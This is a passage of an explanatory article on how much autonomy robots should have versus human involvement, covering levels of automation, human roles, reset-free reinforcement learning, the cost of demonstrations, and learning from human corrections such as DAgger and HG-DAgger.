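# Full autonomy or human feedback: how much human involvement robots should have

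## What is robot autonomy, and what do people in the loop do?

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot senses, decides and acts without human input while it works. Many robotics researchers try to increase it so that robots need less teaching, correction and supervision. But in many places where robots work, people want to stay involved or the law requires them to.

When a robot arm feeds a person who cannot use their hands, each meal involves many choices. One is which piece of food to pick up next, and another is how to lift it, since a fork can spear a slice of carrot but not rice. The right moment to approach the mouth depends on whether the diner is chewing, talking or looking at a friend. The fork can then stop short of the lips or go past them. Either the arm or the diner can make each of these choices. For example, software can select the carrot or the diner can name it, and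 the arm can advance when its camera detects an open mouth or wait for the diner to nod.

### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form that later writers usually cite. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited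 time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

One step on this scale can matter a good deal to a diner. At level 5, the arm shows its choice on a screen and stays still until the diner agrees. At level 6, it starts moving after a few seconds unless the diner objects. If the diner is coughing and cannot answer, the level 6 arm will still bring the carrot toward them, while the level 5 arm will stay still.

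The ten levels mostly concern who decides and who consents. For a robot arm that feeds someone, they have little to do with who looks at the plate or works out what is on it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

| Function | At the table | Arm A | Arm B |
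|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Film the plate and the diner's face | Robot | Robot |
| Analysing it | Tell carrot from chicken, judge whether the mouth is open | Robot | Robot |
| Deciding | Choose the next bite and the moment | Robot | Diner |
| Acting | Pick up the food and carry it to the mouth | Diner, with a joystick worked by the chin | Robot |

Both arms automate three of the four functions, so a single autonomy score would rate them equally. Yet Arm A chooses the food and leaves the physical work to the diner, while Arm B does the physical work and lets the diner choose. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with feeding robots, which found that users want control at particular points of the robot's movement. A single score can't represent that preference.

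Handing a function to the robot also changes the person's work. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The diner with Arm B no longer steers anything, but has to time each instruction to the arm's speed and watch the fork.

### Four human roles

A list of functions shows what the robot leaves to people, but not which people or when. *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) added the human's role to a 2002 classification of human–robot interaction. Four roles matter most in deciding how much human involvement a robot should have.

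A teacher works mainly before the robot starts its job. The teacher supplies human feedback, which is any information about what the robot should do or how well it did. This includes demonstrations, corrections, answers and ratings. The robot uses this feedback to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training a policy to copy a demonstrator's actions is called imitation learning. Demonstrators often record their examples by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot's movements directly. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that combine robots with language models, lists teleoperation as a relatively important source of such data. A teacher for the feeding arm might steer the fork through several hundred pick-ups of different foods.

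A helper responds when the robot gets stuck or asks for information or assistance. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate by itself under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. The helper may understand the situation better than the robot, do something the robot cannot do at all, such as climb stairs, or do a task more competently, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

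Zilberstein then divides these systems by whether their plans include the helper. A Roomba vacuum cleaner plans as if it were alone in the house, with no notion that somebody could carry it upstairs. The Curiosity rover on Mars likewise doesn't include its helpers in its plans. It stops when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to work out a new plan. A vacuum cleaner that did plan for help would text its owner to ask to be carried to the second floor, then wait. Planning around people is hard because they answer late, make mistakes, and need time to switch from other tasks. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" if its plans include human help and it always stays in a safe state while help is on its way. This guarantee depends on an assumption about people, at least that somebody will eventually come. Safe waiting also depends on where the robot stops, since a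 feeding arm can wait several minutes for an answer if it holds the fork well clear of the diner's face, but not if the fork is between the diner's teeth.

A supervisor watches the robot act and can intervene, which means taking over or correcting the robot while it is moving. The role is older than modern robotics. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs can lose track of the task and become less skilled at it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

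The user is the person whose wishes define success, whether or not they operate the robot. If a diner wants to alternate between carrots and chicken, a feeding arm that serves all the carrots first has failed, even if it empties the plate. Users also have autonomy of their own, in a different sense of the word. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) defines it as the ability to act independently and to decide freely about oneself, comprising independence, choice, control and identity. A person who cannot lift a fork lacks independence at the table, but may still have choice and control, depending on how the arm works.

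One diner may fill all four roles in a single meal, or the roles may be split among an engineer who recorded the demonstrations, a remote employee who answers queries, a carer across the table with a stop button, and the diner. When the roles are split, a design that saves one person effort can easily shift that effort to another.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that the robot repeats. With a human in the loop, the robot needs a person's input at some point to carry out its task. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the robot works alone. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI applications, requires full autonomy in this last category under all conditions, including errors and unexpected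 events. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) matches the labels to five levels of user intervention. A system that only recommends actions, or that needs confirmation for each one, has its user in the loop. At level 4 the user supervises generally but doesn't step into each action, and at level 5 the user only specifies the task.

The robot vacuum cleaner shows that these labels are less clear-cut than they look. The *Guideline* lists it as a system with the human out of the loop. Zilberstein counts it as semi-autonomous, because it can trap itself in a tight corner and cannot climb stairs. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, call it fully autonomous when it cleans an assigned area, but say control passes back and forth when its owner carries it from room to room. All of these descriptions are accurate, but they define the task differently.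 The robot can clean a room by itself but needs someone's help to clean a house. Calling a robot autonomous therefore means little without naming a task and a length of time.

The labels also do not show what kind of input a person gives. In teleoperation the person controls the robot's movements directly, often from a distance. In remote assistance a distant person gives advice or makes a decision, but the robot still controls its own movements. For example, a remote assistant might tell the feeding arm that the pale lump on the left is potato and leave the arm to plan the pick-up. In shared autonomy the person's command and the robot's own command are combined at the same moment. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the two, so when a diner pushes the joystick roughly towards the carrot, the software adjusts the path so that the fork reaches it. Kim and colleagues use "shared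 autonomy" more broadly, to include arrangements in which only one party acts at a time. Many engineers call those arrangements traded control and keep them separate from shared control, because the person can look away between turns only when control is traded.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

How much a robot does alone depends on what people allow it to do as well as on what it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which is about software agents, treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer may have an agent do less without its user than it could. Similarly, in some of the robot studies that *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* covers, a language model writes the robot's replies and an experimenter approves each one before the robot speaks. The system could talk without the experimenter, who makes sure the replies are safe and appropriate.

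The law can also require human supervision of a robot that can complete a task by itself. When Zilberstein wrote in 2015, Google's self-driving car could complete an entire trip on its own, but California's motor vehicle department required a steering wheel, brake pedals and a test driver able to take over at any time. The rule had some technical basis. Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of the project, had acknowledged in 2012 that the sensing was not yet reliable enough for certain situations, such as a harmless plastic bag blowing across the road or a police officer signalling traffic to stop. California has since licensed cars with nobody at the wheel.

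A claim about what a robot can do should therefore also state the conditions under which it can do it. Engineers of driverless vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the limits of place, weather, traffic and so on within which a system is guaranteed to operate correctly. A feeding arm might likewise be limited to certain foods, certain lighting and a diner who sits upright. Robots are sometimes permitted to do more than they are able to do, as when a vacuum cleaner is free to roam the whole house but gets stuck under a sofa.

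### Does more autonomy mean less human control?

In 2014, Beer, Fisk and Rogers published a framework for levels of robot autonomy that is among the most influential in the field. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each level corresponds to the robot's abilities to sense, plan and act, and designers should weigh the task's complexity and risks when choosing one. Beer and her co-authors reported one view that more autonomy means less interaction with people, because the robot needs fewer commands, and another that it calls for richer interaction.

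The feeding arm suggests that greater autonomy can reduce the number of exchanges between a person and a robot while making each one more demanding. A diner who steers the arm by joystick issues a constant stream of commands, and the arm doesn't need to interpret nods, chewing or conversation. An arm that chooses when to offer a bite receives far fewer commands, but it has to interpret those signals and show what it is about to do before the fork moves.

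Kim and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating autonomy as the absence of human involvement. They reviewed 500 papers on human–robot interaction from four leading venues. In 238 of them, autonomy was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these meant that the robot operates without a human operator. These counts may be somewhat off, because four researchers annotated a trial batch of 40 papers together but a single researcher judged most of the rest. The reviewers suspect that this loose usage explains some contradictory results. For example, one study found that more autonomy increases trust in a robot and another found that it reduces trust, but the first seems to have measured the absence of human intervention, while the second measured the robot's cognitive capabilities.

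One taxonomy has six forms of robot autonomy. Operational autonomy is how little the operator intervenes while the robot runs. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself pursues a goal. Shared autonomy requires both the human and the robot to be intentionally involved. Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour in advance. Cognitive autonomy concerns how far the robot reasons, and physical autonomy concerns how freely it moves or powers itself.

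The first two matter here because Kim and colleagues treat them as independent. On older scales, 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. A teleoperated robot fits this pattern because the operator is busy and the machine is passive. A swarm of drones does not, because the drones actively pursue goals while the operator is also busy. A robot that wanders at random does not fit either, because it has no operator and no goal.

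This conceptual argument has a limit. For any single choice, such as whether the fork moves now, usually only one party has the final say, so if the arm decides, the diner does not. Over a whole meal, though, the diner can make the choices they care about and still leave much of the work to the arm.

Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that users see it this way. They asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results, on a five-point scale. The statistical model fitted to the answers predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot that users steer themselves, 2.5 for one that acts alone after they have taught it, and 1.5 for one that acts alone on the manufacturer's program. The respondents were mostly young women at one American university, and they judged descriptions rather than working robots. The description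 of the robot that learns from its user also said that the user could take over with a controller, so its higher rating than the manufacturer-programmed robot may be due as much to the override as to the teaching.

A hired professional steered the survey's fourth robot remotely, so it had almost no autonomy. Respondents felt no more in control of it than of the fully autonomous robot.

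## Why do researchers want robots that need less human feedback?

A household robot that a hired professional steers remotely needs an hour of that person's time for every hour it works. Teaching a robot to work alone also takes human time, but more of it comes before the robot starts work. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots increasingly carry out tasks by themselves but still depend on people to improve. People collect and check the data, work out why a robot failed, and choose which changes to keep. The main argument for reducing this dependence is that human time limits how much a robot can learn.

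### What demonstrations cost

The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the job of Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee using a pair of robot arms he controls. After each pour, he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. His employer, Encord, charges robot makers up to $1,000 for an hour of the resulting data.

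Laboratories also collect human demonstrations, on a smaller scale. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each teleoperated demonstration took about 48 seconds, including the time to reset the scene, so 150 took two hours. At that rate, 300 pick-ups for a feeding arm would take four hours, and a new kind of food might need a new set. People also make mistakes. Participants in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) failed at least five times, on average, while giving ten successful demonstrations.

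Recording robot demonstrations takes people much longer than the recordings last. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation required two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour. At a state-funded centre in Wuhan, 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts operate 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). If all 70 work every day, each usable hour takes more than five hours of their time, and other employees then annotate the footage at intervals of a few seconds. The *DROID* (2024) dataset contains 350 hours of recordings, made up of 76,000 demonstrations that 50 people on three continents collected over 12 months.

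Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, report that one hour of data costs $117 in China, based on a quote, and estimate that labour alone costs $290 in North America. They are promoting a cheaper substitute, so they have a reason to favour high figures. Even these prices are not prohibitive. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, in the newsletter Understanding AI. That much data would cost roughly $400,000 to $1 million at those rates.

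Robots may need much more data than they have now. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons. According to the newsletter, most roboticists expect general-purpose robots to need a similarly large collection of data on everyday tasks, and nobody has one. Robots could record this data while they work, but Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because a robot has to be fairly useful before anyone will put it to work.

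Robots can learn with less human teaching without performing worse. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, one short recording of a robot in each of five scenes. The agent rebuilt each task in simulation and wrote a controller to perform it, and a video model made the results look like real footage. On a real robot, policies trained only on this generated data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, against 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the policies trained on generated data succeeded 87 times and the others 46. The experiment covered one two-armed robot and five tasks, and the method works only where a simulator can reproduce the necessary skills.

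### Labels and resets

A robot can also learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It makes an attempt, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, but a person has to reset the scene before each new attempt and often has to judge whether the last one succeeded. *ALOE* (2026) presents a method for training robots this way and lists its reliance on human supervision during real-world attempts as a limitation.

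Putting the scene back the way it was is called a reset. A demonstration or a correction teaches the robot something about the task, but a reset, such as picking a cup up off the floor, does not. Researchers therefore have less reason to keep resets than any other kind of human involvement.

Reinforcement learning may need thousands or even millions of attempts. In simulation, software resets the scene instantly and automatically, so researchers got used to resetting it after every attempt. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu et al., 2021) estimated that typical experiments reset the scene after a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. If a physical robot needed 10,000 attempts and a manual reset every minute, someone would have to attend to it around the clock for almost seven days.

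### Robots that practise alone

Reset-free reinforcement learning, also called autonomous reinforcement learning, makes the robot restore the scene itself. Suppose an arm has to learn to close a door. A forward policy controls the arm first and is rewarded if the door ends up shut. A backward policy then takes over from wherever the arm and door are, and is rewarded for reopening the door. The robot uses the recorded attempts to improve both policies, and the forward policy makes its next attempt from the scene the backward policy left. If the backward policy fails, it can try again, but after a set number of failures the robot stops and calls a person.

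*Leave No Trace*, an early version published by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018, also cuts short any attempt that it predicts will become impossible to undo. Later researchers looked for better moments to call for help. The robot in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learns to recognise situations it cannot reverse and asks for a reset only when it needs one.

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called EARL to compare reset-free methods on six simulated tasks. It resets the scene only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, each step being a single decision by the policy. They judged that a person could reasonably intervene that often on a real robot, since it would mean a visit every few hours or days. The table gives the final policies' average scores, out of 1, on three of the tasks.

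| Training method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reset after every attempt | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The backward policy made up for the missing resets in the mug and door tasks but didn't help in the peg task, where the peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to go into. Frequent resets keep a robot near the places that matter for the task, and without them it can drift away and spend its time practising nothing useful. However, this wandering helped the robot cope with random starting positions in the mug task, where the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 per cent of its performance and the one trained with forward and backward policies lost 14 per cent.

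These results are now out of date. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reported a method that matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and peg tasks. But EARL still includes occasional outside resets, which, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes, leave open how a robot would learn without any.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests FIND, a system that practises largely unattended on a real robot arm. The arm has eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. FIND therefore has no separate policy for resetting the scene. Before each attempt, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, identifies which tasks are possible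 in the current scene. The software picks one at random, favouring those the robot has recently done badly. The model then compares photographs from before and after the attempt to decide whether it succeeded, so nobody has to supply a reward label. In a separate check, its verdicts matched human ones on all 100 pairs of photographs.

Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. In one six-hour run that Fang and colleagues describe as representative, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times: 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position, seven because objects were hard to separate, and two because something had gone out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, and the average was about 12. Someone therefore had to stay close by, rather than visit only every few hours or days.

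FIND also needed human teaching before practice began. Fang and colleagues collected 400 demonstrations, 50 for each task. If each took 48 seconds, as *Real2Sem2Real* measured in a different setting, the demonstrations would have taken more than five hours, nearly as long as the practice run. The approach also depends on tasks that reverse each other, so a robot learning to crack eggs would still need a person to bring more eggs.

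### When help comes too late or costs too much

Sometimes people cannot respond in time to help a robot. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different aerospace companies. One described a mission with a signal delay of an hour or more, in which each operation lasts only a few minutes. An answer to a query sent at the start would arrive long after the operation ended. Unlike the Curiosity rover, a spacecraft cannot always stop and wait halfway through a manoeuvre. Another interviewee said that software steering a craft with low-thrust electric engines can make fine corrections before an operator understands what is happening.

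The interviewees still wanted some human involvement. They expected people to keep setting the goals and to take over after unforeseen failures. One pointed out that computers built for space are often too weak to run complex autonomous software, so people on the ground have to make the harder decisions.

On Earth, researchers want robots that need less human feedback mainly to save labour. A robot that needs one person's constant attention saves no labour unless it works faster than that person could by hand, and teleoperated robots are usually much slower. *EgoRecovery* (2026) reports roughly 50 episodes per operator-hour when people operated a robot and roughly 500 when they performed the tasks themselves. These are rates for gathering training data, so they don't translate directly into housework, but the gap is large enough that there is little point in paying someone to steer a robot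 through a chore they could do in person. Steering can still be worthwhile where the person cannot be present or cannot do the task by hand. Otherwise, a robot saves labour only if its operator can leave it alone most of the time and do something else or look after several robots.

Developing autonomy costs money too. The interviewee who described the hour-long delay also complained that with autonomy "you're spending $100 to save a nickel". Some of the professionals thought autonomy was worth developing only if many missions or many machines would use it. The economic case is strongest for robots built in large numbers and much weaker for a single machine with an unusual job.

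### The human time behind a success rate

It is hard to judge from a robot's success rate alone how much labour it saves. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a robot and an operator who together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks while the robot was still learning. The operator watched every attempt and could take over whenever the policy failed. *Mulligan* reports that the policy's own success rate was low at first, and that the operator generally had to control the robot less as training went on. Because the 98 per cent includes the operator's work, a factory manager deciding whether to buy such a robot would also want to know the operator's hours.

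Sharma and colleagues had made a similar complaint about reinforcement learning. They wrote that the usual experimental set-up "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets", meaning resets that happen automatically whenever the experiment needs them. Neither example shows how common the omission is across robotics.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, show what fuller accounts could look like. They built a low-cost arm with one policy that moves a cube into a tray and another that takes it out. For each attempt, software recorded the time taken, joint movement and any human help. Over 51 minutes of robot time, they compared a rule that made the robot call for help only when the cube was out of reach with one that also made it call after two failures in a row.

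The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts under the first rule and 66 per cent under the second. The difference in human time was much larger, at 2.3 seconds per success under the first rule and 10.4 under the second. The extra calls accounted for only 0.8 of those 10.4 seconds. Most of the rest went on dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. With three sessions under one rule and two under the other, the experiment can't establish which rule is better. But the success rate alone would not have shown how much human time was needed or why. The records count the seconds a person spent helping, but not the time that person spent waiting nearby.

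### When autonomy makes a team worse

More autonomy can also make a robot harder to work with. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested this in a computer game. A human player and a software player had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The 24 participants, all students at Delft University of Technology, played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

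- **Level 1:** the person ordered every small action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
- **Level 2:** one command covered several of these actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
- **Level 3:** the person told the software player to find or deliver a colour, and it chose which rooms to search.
- **Level 4:** the person gave a single command at the start, and the software player made every later decision itself.

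The software player never made a mistake or forgot what it had seen, so the researchers could rule out unreliable automation as the cause of any problems. The only thing it reported was that it had finished a task.

As autonomy rose, participants gave fewer commands and found their partner less demanding to manage, but they found it harder to tell what their partner was doing or would do next. At level 4, both players sometimes carried a block of the same colour when the team needed only one, and the software player blocked its partner from entering rooms far more often than at the other levels. Fifteen of the 24 participants thought the team performed best at level 3, and only four chose level 4. Participants also preferred to play again with the level 3 partner.

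The evidence that teams became slower is weak. Average completion times improved up to a point and then worsened, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The researchers add that 83 per cent of participants did not get their fastest time at level 4, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75 per cent.

Johnson and colleagues blame the confusion on the software player's inability to share what it knew or coordinate its work, a limit they had imposed deliberately. If it had announced that it was fetching the red block, its partner could have gone to look for the blue one. They recommend designing robots from the start to work with others as well as alone, rather than giving them less autonomy. Their explanation of the errors is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the remedy because it had no level 4 partner that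 shared its plans. Better messages also might not satisfy everyone. One participant preferred level 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control".

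## How much do human corrections improve a learning robot?

People who keep some control over a robot can also teach it while it works. When a feeding arm heads for the rim of the plate and the diner steers it back to the carrot, the software can record the diner's movements and train the robot's policy on them. In recent experiments, such corrections have improved policies more than the same amount of extra demonstration data. But corrections are often clumsy, and a policy that copies them closely can get worse.

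### Why a robot that only copies drifts

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns only from recorded demonstrations. Its weakness is that demonstrations mostly cover the situations a competent person gets into. Suppose the feeding arm lowers its fork a centimetre too far to the left. The demonstrator never did that, so no example shows how to reach the carrot from there. The arm's next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and the error can grow.

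Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an upper limit on how much worse than the demonstrator a policy trained by plain imitation can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step receives a penalty from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the situations the demonstrator met, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability ε. The policy's expected total penalty is then at most the demonstrator's plus εT². The square arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. No generally better limit is possible for plain imitation, because on some known problems the extra penalty does grow with T².

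Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to stop errors from compounding. A policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. If a robot arm drifts to the left, the training data will then include examples of what to do from there.

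The corresponding limit grows with T rather than T². If a policy has probability ε of disagreeing with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with a run in which the expert does everything, then hand the robot one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u, and only if the robot and the expert disagree at that step, so the total over T steps is at most uεT. DAgger finds a policy that meets this limit, to within a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

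For example, suppose that ε is 0.01 and T is 100, so the arm errs once in every hundred decisions and the task takes a hundred decisions. For plain imitation, the limit on the extra cost is 0.01 × 100², or 100. Since 100 is also the highest possible cost of a 100-step run, the arm could fail from start to finish and still be within the limit. A task of ten decisions would have a limit of 1, so making the task ten times longer makes the limit a hundred times larger. With DAgger, the limit for the 100-step task is 0.01 × 100 × u, or u. This is 1 if each mistake adds at most one bad step, and 5 if the expert needs up to five bad steps to correct a mistake.

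These worst cases do not show how well a robot will usually do. If the arm had a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step and never recovered from an error, it would spend an average of about 37 of its 100 steps in error. That is bad, but much better than the worst case of 100, and a real arm would recover from some of its errors.

The limits also do not show that DAgger will help with a given task. If the arm knocks the bowl onto the floor, the expert cannot put the food back, so u can be as large as T and DAgger's limit is no better than the one for plain imitation. The two values of ε are also different quantities, because a robot's own mistakes take it into a wider range of situations than a demonstrator meets. The robot may therefore need far more data to reach an error rate of 0.01 across all of them. Finally, the mathematics assumes that the expert's labels are worth copying and leaves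 out the hours the expert spends supplying them.

### From labels to takeovers

DAgger suits a computer expert better than a human one. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a planning program supplied the labels for a Super Mario game. A human expert has to choose actions for a robot that may not carry them out. In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss determines at each moment whether the robot takes the person's action or its own. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the labels worse. If a car responds to the steering wheel only some of the time, the driver will sense a lag and may start to overcorrect, so the policy learns from steering that the driver would not normally use.

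Human-gated DAgger, a method from Kelly and colleagues, lets the person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the person judges that the car is in danger. The person then has sole control until the car is safe again, and only these stretches go into the training data. They tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car and simulated obstacles. Every method tested started from a policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

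In simulation, policies trained with HG-DAgger left the road and hit obstacles less often than those trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning, and they improved more steadily. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. That fits the explanation about lag, but the experiment didn't measure how the driver's steering changed. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

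Sirius (Liu and colleagues, 2023) has a person and a policy share a real job and retrains the policy on both the person's actions and its own, whereas HG-DAgger learns nothing from what the robot does by itself. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Sirius as weighting each piece of data based on an estimate of human trust, so where people stepped in affects how much each action counts. The policy still learns by copying, so its performance depends heavily on how well people perform.

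HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, combines corrections with reinforcement learning on a real robot. The robot practises, a person takes over when it gets into trouble, and the software stores the robot's actions, the person's actions and the rewards. Because it also learns from rewards, the robot can in principle find a better way to do the task than the person showed it. Researchers disagree about how much this method relies on good corrections. *ROVE* (2026) places it among the methods that treat interventions as optimal, whereas Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues write in *Q-OIL* (2026) that it makes minimal assumptions about how people intervene.

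In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a much larger policy, π\*0.6. This is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A second model, the critic, estimates how well the task is going and marks each short sequence of actions as better or worse than usual. The policy trains on all the marked sequences and can then be instructed to produce the better kind. Gu and colleagues point out that RECAP alternates between collecting data and training the policy, so the robot cannot benefit from a correction until the next training phase.

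### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

A robot will usually improve if it gets more data of any kind, so a fair test compares corrections with an equal number of new demonstrations. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, made this comparison on two real tasks. A robot arm sorted three coloured cubes into matching containers scattered over a table, and put a disk on the pole of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with only 2 millimetres to spare. They trained a policy on 25 demonstrations, then added either 25 more demonstrations or 25 corrections. People made the corrections with a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller or a small "leader" arm that moves along with the robot, so its position already matches the robot's when a person takes hold of it. The table gives success rates over 50 trials and the time spent collecting the additional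 data.

| Data added to the first 25 demonstrations | Cube sorting | Time | Disk insertion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – | 54% | – |
| 25 demonstrations | 40% | 1,233 s | 60% | 474 s |
| 25 corrections by keyboard | 48% | 335 s | 66% | 261 s |
| 25 corrections by virtual-reality controller | 62% | 267 s | 74% | 333 s |
| 25 corrections by leader arm | 64% | 253 s | 86% | 227 s |

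Corrections made with the leader arm raised success well above what the extra demonstrations achieved, and they took half the time or less. A correction covers only the part of the task that went wrong, so it is shorter and contains fewer movements the policy already knows. It can also reveal unexpected problems. Yan and colleagues expected the disk to be hard to insert, but the policy struggled more with picking it up. But on two simulated tasks, the gains over extra demonstrations were only 8 and 10 percentage points, and differences that small could easily be due to chance in 50 trials.

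The collection times probably understate how much operator time corrections take. With the leader arm, each correction to the cube task took about ten seconds, which seems too short to include much of the time the operator spent watching the robot work unaided. The same 25 corrections also helped much less when people steered with a keyboard, which gave them poor control, so the number of corrections alone is not a reliable measure of how much the robot was taught.

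Gu and colleagues corrected a robot and retrained it while it was still working. Their system, TIDE, controls two arms that insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, fold a towel, hang a towel on a hanger and pack a metal chain into a box. A person watches each attempt and takes over when necessary. The software labels each sequence of 50 actions as the person's or the policy's, leaves out sequences that contain both, and sends the robot an updated policy after every five successful attempts. Each task took less than an hour from the first attempt to the final policy, with training on eight H100 processors.

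The training data for the screwdriver task came from 41 successful attempts lasting 21.6 minutes in total, and the person controlled the robot for only 3.69 per cent of the frames, or about 48 seconds. This excludes any takeovers in failed attempts, which the software discarded. The person also had to watch throughout and confirm each success.

Gu and colleagues then tested the final policies without human intervention, over 20 trials per task. TIDE made more progress on all four tasks than a policy trained on the same amount of new demonstrations. But it did about as well as a policy that received corrections for the same length of time but learned from them only afterwards. TIDE completed the same number of screwdriver trials as that policy, one more on each towel task, and two more on the chain task. Updating the robot during the session made improvements available sooner, but there is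 only weak evidence that it improved the final policy.

TIDE's results also suggest that a robot shouldn't learn only from the moments when people step in. On the screwdriver task, the full system completed an average of 80 per cent of the task's milestones. It averaged 65 per cent without the labels showing who had acted, and 67.5 per cent with only the human sequences. Learning from its own successful movements seems to have helped the policy keep what it could already do. This comparison covers one task and one training session for each version.

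### Corrections to a humanoid

Takeovers are harder when the robot is humanoid. *ROVE* tested a humanoid with dexterous hands on wiping handwriting off a whiteboard and putting a slice of bread into a toaster. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then has to match the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first, pull a hand back or need time to get used to the robot's position.

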